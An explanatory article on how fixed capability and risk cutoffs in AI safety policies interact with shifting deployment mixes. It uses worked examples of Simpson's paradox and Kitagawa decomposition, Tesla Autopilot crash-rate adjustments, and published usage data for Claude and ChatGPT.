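# Fixed capability and risk cutoffs for AI systems when their use changes over time

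## What are cutoffs for AI systems, and what is a deployment mix?

A cutoff for an AI system is a score, fixed in advance, that triggers a decision when the system crosses it, such as adding a safeguard, holding a review, or halting training or release. AI companies set cutoffs in their safety policies, and legislators have written a few into law. Some cutoffs are based on what a system can do, others on how much harm people expect from it. In both cases, one number or level represents a wide range of behaviour, which depends partly on who uses the system and for what. That use can change while the model and the cutoff stay the same.

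A model recently crossed the Critical cutoff for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model meets this cutoff if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was that capable. The company paused every Astra activity that fell short of its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its new measures included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). OpenAI's 1 September post, *Path to Astra*, confirmed that Astra met the cutoff,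 the first of the company's models to do so.

The consequence of crossing stood in the policy beforehand. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes the rule in a comparison of twelve company policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Nothing in the definition of Critical refers to how many people will use Astra or what they will ask of it. (OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports.)

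### Kinds of cutoff

The simplest kind is a cutoff on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The developer then has extra duties, including evaluating the model and assessing and reducing its risks.

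A capability threshold, such as Astra's Critical level, is a cutoff on what a model can do, and it serves as a proxy for the harm the model could enable. Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold, and the tests differ in cost and in the strength of their evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, surveys these tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The cheapest compare a new model's benchmark results with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. Others check whether the model supplies a skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The most demanding simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help, and compare the success rates.

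Researchers use the term "capability threshold" in different ways. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, defined it for their 166 expert participants in terms of both capabilities and adequate safeguards. Others define it by capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response when a system crosses the threshold. The survey used a separate term, "red lines", for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

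A risk threshold is a cutoff on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a form such a threshold might take: an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. An OECD blog post with the same title cites a numerical example from aviation, the US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

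For outcome-based cutoffs, evaluators list intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then assess whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta's version takes the planned release into account, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), so a model could be placed at a higher level if anyone can download it than if the company hosts it. Policies also apply cutoffs in sequence. When a model crosses a capability threshold, developers assess whether it is acceptable to release with its safeguards, considering how well the safeguards will work and how resilient society is.

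A monitor is an automated classifier that scores a running system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those above a cutoff. It scores a single conversation or command rather than the model as a whole. An alert allows staff to step in while the system is running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxing and blocking safeguards.

### Why capability stands in for risk

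Most company policies use capability thresholds; METR found them in nine of the twelve policies it compared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains this choice as a trade-off between how directly a measure relates to harm and how well it can be measured. Compute is easy to measure but relates only indirectly to harm. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and evaluators who look only at large models may spend their time on harmless ones. Estimated risk relates most directly to harm, but good estimates need a record of past failures, which AI mostly lacks, and its failures may take new forms. Capability falls between the two, since evaluators can test it today and it relates more directly to harm than compute does.

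The Forum's members wrote many of the policies in question, so the brief is partly a defence of their own practice. Its view of compute, at least, has support from a wider group of experts. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues largely agreed that compute should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable risk, and that different types of cutoff should serve different purposes. The survey's designers concede that the questionnaire may have influenced participants slightly, because it did not include a direct question about whether cutoffs are a suitable tool.

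The Frontier Model Forum notes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that many company thresholds also don't specify whether they refer to a model's raw capability or to what a particular user can do with it. A model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets for an expert may be unable to do so for a novice.

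Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when it makes decisions. To set a capability threshold this way, analysts lay out how a model could contribute to some harm, estimate how the likelihood of the harm grows with the model's abilities, and look for the level of ability at which the estimate reaches the limit. Evaluators can then test each new model for that ability, which is easier than estimating its risk from scratch.

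The argument for basing capability thresholds on risk limits is that risk limits are more principled. They state directly what society is supposed to tolerate, and people can debate them without knowing how language models work. A capability threshold set without a risk limit is hard to criticise or revise, since outsiders cannot tell how much danger it is meant to allow. The main argument against this approach is that risk estimates for AI are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues accept this, so they want the estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. According to the *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* post, participants at the AI Action Summit had the same worry about translating risk limits into capabilities, and added that frontier AI has no single purpose and little incident history. Some replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss such limits.

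Company practice still falls short of the recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework only partial credit on this point. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition.

Even a company that did derive its capability thresholds from risk limits would need assumptions about use. Risk depends on more than capability, so an analyst who works back from a risk limit has to assume how many people will have access to the model and what skills and aims they will have. When those assumptions stop being true, the same capability threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of risk.

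### The deployment mix and two formulas

A system's deployment mix is the share of its use that goes to each kind of task, user and context. Each kind of use is called a stratum (plural "strata"), a term from survey statistics. One stratum might be coding by agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Another might be health questions from the public. The stratum rate is how often the event of interest, such as a misbehaviour, occurs within one stratum.

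Write wₖ for the share of stratum k and rₖ for its rate. The aggregate rate over all uses is then

R = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

where Σₖ means "add up over all strata". Because the shares sum to one, R is a weighted average. A benchmark score has the same form: rₖ becomes the success rate on tasks of type k, and wₖ the share of the test that its designers gave to that type, which need not resemble anybody's actual use.

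R contains neither the amount of use nor the gravity of what goes wrong. Expected harm over a period, H, needs both. Let N be the number of uses in the period and sₖ the severity, meaning the average harm that one event does in stratum k:

H = N × Σₖ wₖ rₖ sₖ

The closest published formula to this one is for criminal misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attack attempts per year by the probability of success and by the harm per successful attack, adds up the results over types of attack, and subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. It then applies a multiplier for how the model is released, so the same capability can lead to very different amounts of harm. The multiplier is 1 for a public API (access over the internet to a model that the company hosts), lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open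 weights, which anyone can copy and strip of safeguards. Most of the input values are the paper's own illustrative assumptions, so it is better support for the form of the calculation than for its results.

A hypothetical example shows how much R and H can differ. An assistant serves two strata, chat and coding agents. Each misbehaviour causes 1 unit of harm in chat and 5 units in coding-agent use.

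| Month | Uses | Chat / agent share | Misbehaviours per 10,000 uses, chat / agents | R per 10,000 uses | H in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 million | 80% / 20% | 1 / 6 | 2 | 680 |
| June, use has doubled | 2 million | 80% / 20% | 1 / 6 | 2 | 1,360 |
| June, more agents, each safer | 1 million | 60% / 40% | 1 / 3.5 | 2 | 760 |

In January the million uses produce 200 misbehaviours, 80 in chat and 120 by agents, which add up to 80 + 5 × 120 = 680 units of harm. If use doubles and nothing else changes, R stays at 2 per 10,000 while harm doubles. A company with a cutoff at 3 per 10,000 would see no reason to act. In the last row the agents' rate has fallen by over 40 per cent and total use is flat, yet harm is up by 12 per cent, because agents account for a larger share of the remaining misbehaviours and each of theirs does five times as much harm as one in chat.

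Whether this is a defect depends on whom the cutoff is meant to protect. Aviation's limit per flight-hour protects the individual passenger, whose risk does not grow when other people fly more, although the expected number of accidents does. Nuclear limits, which Koessler and colleagues also discuss, apply per reactor-year, so they cover everything one plant does in a year, but the total national risk still rises with each new plant. When a single event would be catastrophic, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one, which is 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ for N independent uses that each carry risk R. If R is one in a million, that chance is about 9.5 per cent for 100,000 uses and about 18 per cent for 200,000.

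### What can move under a cutoff

Apart from the amount of use, three things can move: the shares, the stratum rates, and the scale on which somebody measures them.

The shares in a deployment mix shift when a company adds a product, gains a new type of customer or changes a price, even if the model stays the same. Any aggregate rate from live use can change immediately, as can a risk estimate that accounts for actual use. A monitor still flags cases at the same score, but prevalence (the share of cases in which the event it looks for is present) differs between strata, so both the number of alerts and the proportion that are genuine can change. Capability scores don't change, because a test has its own list of tasks, but they become a worse guide to harm if the original risk analysis assumed different users.

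A stratum rate changes when behaviour changes within one kind of use. The cause can be a new model version, a new tool, a tighter safeguard, or users who have learned to get round an old one. All of these affect risk estimates, outcome-based assessments and the workload of monitors. Anything that extends what a system can do may also take it over a capability threshold. For example, a model that is below the threshold on its own may reach it once it can run code and browse the web. OpenAI accounts for this by defining its Critical level for a model that has the right tools.

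A measuring scale has changed when the same performance no longer earns the same score. The Frontier Model Forum describes how benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top, and how developers then write harder variants or look for new tasks. A score of 60 per cent on the new test doesn't represent the same performance as 60 per cent on the old one, so a capability threshold set in points has to be adjusted. Retraining a monitor can also change what its scores mean. The Forum also lists perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as an earlier and more continuous signal during training.

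Whether a model stays within a risk threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. A company may use the world in a fixed year as the baseline, or whatever is already available when the model comes out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". If each of five successive models adds 2 per cent to the risk left by the previous one, each stays within a 3 per cent limit, but together they add more than 10 per cent. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a company may struggle to keep to one when competitors do not, and threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

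Compute cutoffs are the only kind these changes don't affect, because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't depend on who uses it, or on shares or rates. But the link between compute and risk still weakens. As algorithms improve, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can do what once required more. A small model with a hundred million users may also do more harm than a large one that is never used outside the laboratory.

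## How can a score cross a cutoff when the model has not changed?

An aggregate score can cross a cutoff because people have moved to riskier uses of the same model. An invented example with round numbers shows the arithmetic.

A company offers one model for chat, agentic coding and biology research. The company reviews the model if it misbehaves more than 15 times per 100,000 uses overall.

| | Chat | Agentic coding | Biology research | Aggregate per 100,000 uses |
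|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviours per 100,000 uses | 5 | 60 | 200 | |
| Shares at launch | 90% | 9% | 1% | 11.9 |
| Shares a year later | 70% | 28% | 2% | 24.3 |

The launch figure is 0.90 × 5 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 200 = 11.9. With the later shares it is 24.3, though the model has not changed. If the shares shift at a steady pace, the aggregate reaches 15 after three months, when chat still makes up 85 per cent of use. Most of the rise comes from coding, whose contribution grows from 5.4 to 16.8. Biology research is much riskier per use, but its share is so small that doubling it adds only 2 points.

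This crossing reflects a real increase in risk. A use picked at random is twice as likely to go wrong as it was at launch, so the 24.3 matters to anyone who cares about the overall rate of misbehaviour. But an engineer who looks for a new fault in the model will not find one. The company can't tell from the aggregate alone whether to repair the model or to look at what people now use it for.

### Better in every use, worse overall

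Suppose the company then releases a new model that misbehaves a fifth less often in every stratum, so the rates fall to 4, 48 and 160. Under the new mix, its aggregate is 0.70 × 4 + 0.28 × 48 + 0.02 × 160 = 19.44, which is still above the cutoff and 63 per cent higher than the old model's 11.9 at launch. Someone who compared only those two figures would conclude that the new model was worse. Under the launch mix, the new model would have scored 9.52.

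This is Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. A pattern that holds within every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined. That happens here because the two averages weight the groups differently. If both models had served the same mix, the one with the lower rate in every group would also have had the lower overall rate.

The paradox can also hide a worsening model, which is the more worrying case for a safety cutoff. If every rate rises by a fifth from its original value, to 6, 72 and 240, while users shift towards chat and the shares become 96, 3.5 and 0.5 per cent, the aggregate is 9.48. The score has improved and does not trigger the cutoff, even though the model is worse in all three uses.

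### How much of the change comes from the mix?

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a difference between two aggregate rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates themselves. Demographers use it, for example, to compare death rates in countries whose populations differ in age. Write w₁ₖ and r₁ₖ for the share and rate of stratum k in the first period, and w₂ₖ and r₂ₖ for the second. Then

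R₂ − R₁ = Σₖ (w₂ₖ − w₁ₖ) × (r₁ₖ + r₂ₖ)/2 + Σₖ (r₂ₖ − r₁ₖ) × (w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ)/2

The composition effect is the sum of share changes, each multiplied by the average of the old and new rates. The rate effect is the sum of rate changes, each multiplied by the average of the old and new shares. Together, they add up to the 7.54 rise in the aggregate between the old model at launch and the new model a year later.

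| Stratum | Change in share × average rate | Change in rate × average share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.20 × 4.5 = −0.90 | −1 × 0.80 = −0.80 |
| Agentic coding | +0.19 × 54 = +10.26 | −12 × 0.185 = −2.22 |
| Biology research | +0.01 × 180 = +1.80 | −40 × 0.015 = −0.60 |
| Total | **+11.16** (composition effect) | **−3.62** (rate effect) |

The changed mix of uses raised the score by 11.16, and the better model lowered it by 3.62. The composition total is more meaningful than its separate rows because any share that one use loses must go to others. Chat's −0.90 doesn't mean that losing chat users made the service safer, because chat's lost share went to riskier uses.

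Kitagawa's averaging is one of several ways to split the change, and the others give different numbers. Weighting the change in shares by the old model's rates gives a composition effect of +12.40 and a rate effect of −4.86. Using the new model's rates instead gives +9.92 and −2.38. Both pairs add up to 7.54, and Kitagawa's figures are halfway between them. Measuring both effects from the starting point gives +12.40 and −2.38, and the analyst must then report the remaining −2.48 as a joint effect of the two changes.

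The choice of reference rates changes only the size of the effects in this example, but it can also change an effect's sign if the new model alters which uses are risky. Suppose the new model had left chat at 5 but cut coding to 2 and biology research to 20. The move out of chat still adds 12.40 at the old rates, but it subtracts 0.42 at the new rates because coding is now the safest use. A company that could pick its reference rates after seeing the results could then report whichever result it preferred, so it should commit to a method when it sets the cutoff.

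The method can handle several factors at once, such as the type of task and the type of customer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives formulas for any number of factors. The manual also warns against confusing decomposition with regression, which measures how well one characteristic predicts another. For example, race might help predict whether a person is poor, but a change in a country's racial composition explains little of the change in its poverty rate. Similarly, biology research is the best predictor of misbehaviour in the invented example, but coding accounts for most of the rise because its share grew so much more.

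The split also doesn't identify causes. If the new model is much better at programming, programmers may have come for that reason, in which case the company's release caused part of the composition effect.

### How far can the mix alone move a score?

A change of mix cannot move an aggregate if every stratum has the same rate, because the weighted average equals that rate whatever the weights. If the shares are fixed, as they are in a benchmark, the mix cannot change. Shifts between strata can also cancel out by chance, but a company can't plan on that. It can't rely on equal rates either, because the next model may not preserve them.

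Outside these cases there is still a limit on how far the mix can move the score. With the rates held constant, the change is

ΔR = Σₖ Δwₖ rₖ

where Δwₖ is the change in the share of stratum k. The shares always sum to one, so the growing strata gain exactly as much as the shrinking ones lose. Call this amount D. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes, ½ Σₖ |Δwₖ|, because the full sum counts each move once as a loss and once as a gain. The aggregate rises most if all of D leaves the stratum with the lowest rate and goes to the one with the highest, and it falls most if the move runs the other way. Therefore

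|ΔR| ≤ D × (r_max − r_min)

In the invented example, D is ½ × (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.01) = 0.20, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates is 195. The limit is therefore 0.20 × 195 = 39, about three times the actual rise of 12.4. The score would have risen by 39 if all the use that left chat had gone to biology research.

The bound also shows how much use can shift before the score could cross the cutoff. At launch the score is 3.1 below the cutoff, and 3.1 / 195 is about 0.016, so the unchanged model cannot cross it if less than 1.6 per cent of use changes stratum. This is a narrow margin for a service that is adding products. If the company can rule out growth in biology research, the margin rises to about 5.6 per cent, because the gap between chat and coding is only 55. To apply the bound, a company needs only the two extreme rates and an estimate of how much use has moved.

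### When the strata are too coarse

All of this assumes that the strata are narrow enough. Each stratum contains a mix of uses, and if that mix shifts, the stratum's rate changes even though the model behaves as before.

Suppose the company keeps records only for "general use", which combines chat and coding, and for biology research. At launch, general use has a rate of 10 per 100,000. A year later, with the same model still running, the rate is 20.7 because coding makes up much more of general use. Kitagawa's formula, applied to these two strata, assigns 10.55 of the overall rise of 12.4 to changes in their rates and only 1.85 to composition. Engineers would look for why the model had become twice as bad in general use, even though the whole rise came from the mix of uses. If the company had merged coding with biology research instead, the combined rate would have dropped from 74 to 69.3,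 and the company could have claimed an improvement even though the model had not changed.

Finer strata reduce the problem but leave less data in each. In a sample of 100,000 uses at launch, 1,000 are for biology research, and about two of those involve misbehaviour. Two cases are far too few to tell whether the true rate is 200 or 100 per 100,000.

### A measured case: Tesla's Autopilot

One of the better-documented real examples is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures on how many miles its cars drove between crashes with Autopilot on and off. The cars went much farther between crashes with Autopilot on, but drivers used it mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile whoever is driving.

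In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall, then at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, estimated how much of the gap came from the roads. He used Tesla's quarterly reports covering July 2018 to March 2021 to compare Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas whose active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, were on. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or other active restraint deployed.

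Tesla did not publish mileage by type of road, so Goodall took it from a study that had tracked 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, mostly around Boston. In that study, 93 per cent of Autopilot miles and 30 per cent of manually driven miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which he treated as freeways. He used a separate study of 3,500 American drivers for the difference in risk, 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it, and for the share of ordinary driving done on freeways, 28 per cent.

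Tesla reported 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2021. Suppose 93% of those miles were on freeways and the crash rate on other roads was 2.01 times the freeway rate, x. Then 0.93x + 0.07 × 2.01x = 23.9, so the freeway rate is about 22.3 and the rate on other roads is about 44.9. Weighting these two rates by the ordinary mix of freeway and other driving gives 38.6. The same adjustment barely changes the rate for manual driving, which was already close to the ordinary mix.

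| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual, active safety on | Autopilot lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021, as reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| First quarter of 2021, adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |
| Average of eleven quarters, as reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Average of eleven quarters, adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |

On average, the adjustment reduces Autopilot's advantage from 43 per cent to 10 per cent. In two of the eleven quarters, Autopilot does worse than manual driving after the adjustment. Goodall also adjusted for age, since nearly half of Tesla owners were between 55 and 74 and few were under 25, the group that crashes most. That raised the crash rates by about 11 per cent. The age adjustment does not affect the gap between Autopilot and manual driving, because he had only one age distribution for all Tesla owners, but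 it matters for comparisons with the general public. He could not make that comparison directly, because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear to match with national data.

The 10 per cent figure is rough. Goodall lists five assumptions behind it, including that the 2018 Boston data still described how people used Autopilot and that the 2.01 ratio held for Teslas. By the same arithmetic, Autopilot's average advantage disappears if other roads are about 2.3 times as risky as freeways. Tesla has since published baseline figures, which it says come from its own manually driven cars, that imply a ratio of 2.97. That ratio would make Autopilot about 18 per cent worse than manual driving. Tesla may draw the line between highways and other roads differently from Goodall, so this only tests how sensitive his result is to the ratio. It is much clearer that the correction shrinks Autopilot's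 advantage than how much of that advantage remains.

In January 2023 Tesla revised its published crash data, merging its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, and correcting some double counting. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) reports that in eight of eleven quarters the merged crash rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced. A merged rate is a weighted average of the original two and must fall between them, so something other than the merger must have changed. Goodall thought it likely that some crashes with active safety features on were missing from the new totals, but he could not confirm this from public data. For the first quarter of 2021, the revision raised Autopilot's apparent advantage over the published comparison group from 51 to 79 per cent.

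### What later crash data show

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also drives on city streets, and the company now reports highway and other driving separately. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this a good start but says "highway" may be too broad a category. Fatality rates on state highways can be five or more times those on interstates, so even a highway-only comparison can be unfair. Koopman also suspects that drivers turn FSD on for easier miles, and he concludes that Tesla's report provides no useful evidence about whether FSD is safe in practice. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* adds that Tesla compares its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet, and its own airbag crashes with a federal count that includes milder ones. The difference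 in fleet age is another composition effect, but reweighting can't fix the crash comparison because the two counts measure different things.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, splits the company's North American data into four classes of road. Within each class, FSD had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This is better evidence than a single average, because a greater share of highway driving can't explain a gap within one class. But Tesla concedes that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may affect when drivers switch the system on.

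The electric-vehicle news site EVwire lists the European figures by road type, so they can be adjusted for where the cars were driven. Per kilometre, manually driven Teslas had 4.1 times as many collisions as those on FSD. But FSD did 64 per cent of its driving on highways, against 45 per cent for the manual cars. Adjusting FSD's figures to the manual cars' mix of roads reduces the factor to about 3.1, and adjusting the manual cars' figures to FSD's mix reduces it to about 3.4. The results differ because FSD's advantage was greater on highways than elsewhere. Goodall's method could not produce such a difference, since he applied the same risk ratio to both groups. FSD had only 12 collisions in all, and three more off the highway would have lowered the first adjusted factor from 3.1 to 2.4.

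Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has taken a similar approach to the human crash rates used for comparison. Its researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) published separate benchmark rates for freeways and surface streets, whereas earlier benchmarks had covered only surface streets.

The mix of roads FSD drives on has also changed over time. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent between November 2025 and October 2026. Over the same period, the major collision rate in North America fell by about 15 per cent. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives Tesla's November 2025 figure as one major collision per 5.1 million miles, and Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives one per 6.0 million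 by October 2026. If FSD crashes more often per mile off the highway, as it did in Europe, the change in mix kept the overall rate from falling further and hid part of an improvement.

Motorhead, a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, interprets the trend the opposite way. In crash reports to the US road-safety regulator, crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in which airbags deployed rose from January to September by 160 per cent on highways and 186 per cent elsewhere compared with a year earlier. In Tesla's own reports, major collisions rose by about 121 per cent while miles grew by about 160 per cent. The two sets of reports cover different periods and may not count the same crashes, so neither is enough to tell whether FSD became safer on a given type of road.

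## How much does the use of AI systems change over time?

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, because they hold the logs of what people ask their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the most detailed series, and OpenAI has published a large study of ChatGPT. In both, the shares of different uses have changed by several percentage points within months. Some of these changes are seasonal, and some result from the companies' own releases.

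### What people use Claude for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, through which other companies build Claude into their software. Both samples date from 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude answered set questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether its purpose was work, coursework or personal, and matched it to a job task in O*NET, a US database of occupations. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Both periods run from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain the changes.

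| Share of use | First figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework, Claude.ai | 19% (Nov 2025) | 12% (Feb 2026) |
| Personal use, Claude.ai | 35% (Nov 2025) | 42% (Feb 2026) |
| Computer and mathematical tasks, Claude.ai | 40% (Mar 2025) | 34% (Nov 2025), 35% (Feb 2026) |
| Computer and mathematical tasks, API | 44% (Aug 2025) | 46% (Nov 2025) |
| Ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | 21% (Jan 2025) | 24% (Nov 2025), 19% (Feb 2026) |
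| Ten most common tasks, API | 28% (Aug 2025) | 32% (Nov 2025), 33% (Feb 2026) |

Coursework's share of use fell by seven percentage points in three months and personal use rose by seven, so work was at about 46 per cent on both dates. D, the share of use that changed category, was therefore 0.07. D could be higher with finer categories, but not lower, because moves within "work" or "personal" would also count. For comparison, the invented service in the previous section could have crossed its cutoff once 1.6 per cent of use had moved from the safest stratum to the riskiest. How much a shift from coursework to personal use matters depends on how often Claude misbehaves in each, which the Economic Index doesn't measure.

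Anthropic attributes the shift to students in some countries being on winter break in early February and to an increase in sign-ups around that time, which brought in more casual users. The effect of the break ends when term starts, but the increase in casual users may last. If a company had reset a cutoff using February's mix, the cutoff would have partly reflected a temporary school holiday.

The mix of uses also changes within a week. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling. Personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends, counting both chat and Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks. Requests about tax in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If misbehaviour is more common in personal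 use, a score calculated daily could cross its cutoff every Saturday and drop back every Monday. Averaging over whole weeks would remove this weekly cycle, but not the effect of the tax deadline or the academic year.

Some use moves from one product to another. Anthropic says coding is migrating from Claude.ai to the API, largely through Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The table only partly supports this. The share of Claude.ai use that involves computer and mathematical tasks is well below its March 2025 peak, but it hardly changed between November and February. To the extent that coding did move, anyone who tracked only Claude.ai would have seen it decline while people were handing more of it to agents elsewhere.

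### ChatGPT and the share of work

The shift was larger among ChatGPT's consumers. Gizmodo reported that work fell from 47 per cent of use in June 2024 to 27 per cent later. These figures come from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic and by whether they concerned work. The data run from roughly May 2024 to June 2025, according to Silicon Canals, and cover only consumer plans. OpenAI puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while the HBS AI Institute, with which one of the researchers is associated, puts it at about 1.1 million.

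The number of work messages grew over this period even though their share of all messages fell from 47 to 27 per cent, so the total number of messages must have grown by more than 74 per cent. Harm from work-related use could therefore have risen even as that use counted for less in an aggregate rate.

The researchers grouped users by when they had joined and found that the change came mainly from people within each group changing what they used ChatGPT for, rather than from new customers with different interests. A company that had stopped accepting new users in June 2024 would probably still have seen most of the shift.

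The two companies' services also differ from each other more than either has changed over time. Programming made up 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, whereas computer and mathematical tasks make up about a third of Claude.ai conversations. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A misbehaviour rate averaged over one company's users is therefore a poor guide to the rate another company would find, even if the two models behaved identically on every kind of task.

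### How much people delegate

Risk depends on how much users let a model do unsupervised, as well as on what they use it for. Anthropic calls a conversation "directive" if the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. On Claude.ai, directive conversations rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Extending the trend from January to August would have given a forecast of about 44 per cent for November. Between August and November, Anthropic added features such as persistent memory that may have encouraged people to collaborate more. It also changed the model that classified the conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such changes tend to have modest effects, but the new classifier may account for some of the seven-point drop.

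Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a company tracking only the median would have missed the change among the most ambitious uses, where an agent can do the most before anyone checks its work.

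The longest Claude Code turns grew steadily, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, though, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The longest turns also became slightly shorter after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the decline came from these new users and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

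New users supervise Claude Code differently from experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This comparison covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually heavy user. Some of the difference may therefore have existed from the start.

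The study also covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on the API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified 73 per cent as having a human involved in some way and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, as irreversible. These figures cover one period, so they don't show a trend. Anthropic expects agents to spread to fields where mistakes have worse consequences than a bug in a program.

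On a five-point scale, Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points more autonomy than chat and Cowork conversations. Using a breakdown similar to Kitagawa's method, Anthropic attributes about 0.25 points, or two thirds of the gap, to people delegating more when they want the same kind of output (a rate effect), and about 0.12 to the different mix of outputs (a composition effect). Someone who wants a blog post typically goes through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but gives Claude Code a single prompt. The gap persists when the class of model is the same, at 0.26 points for Sonnet. A user who switches products can therefore move to a riskier way of working without changing the task or the model.

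Use has continued to grow since these measurements. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Among Anthropic's staff, the share of interactive AI sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Few workplaces resemble an AI developer, so that figure is weak evidence of how other companies use agents.

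### Why the mix depends on the model

Much of the change in a deployment mix comes from the company's own models, tools, prices and safeguards.

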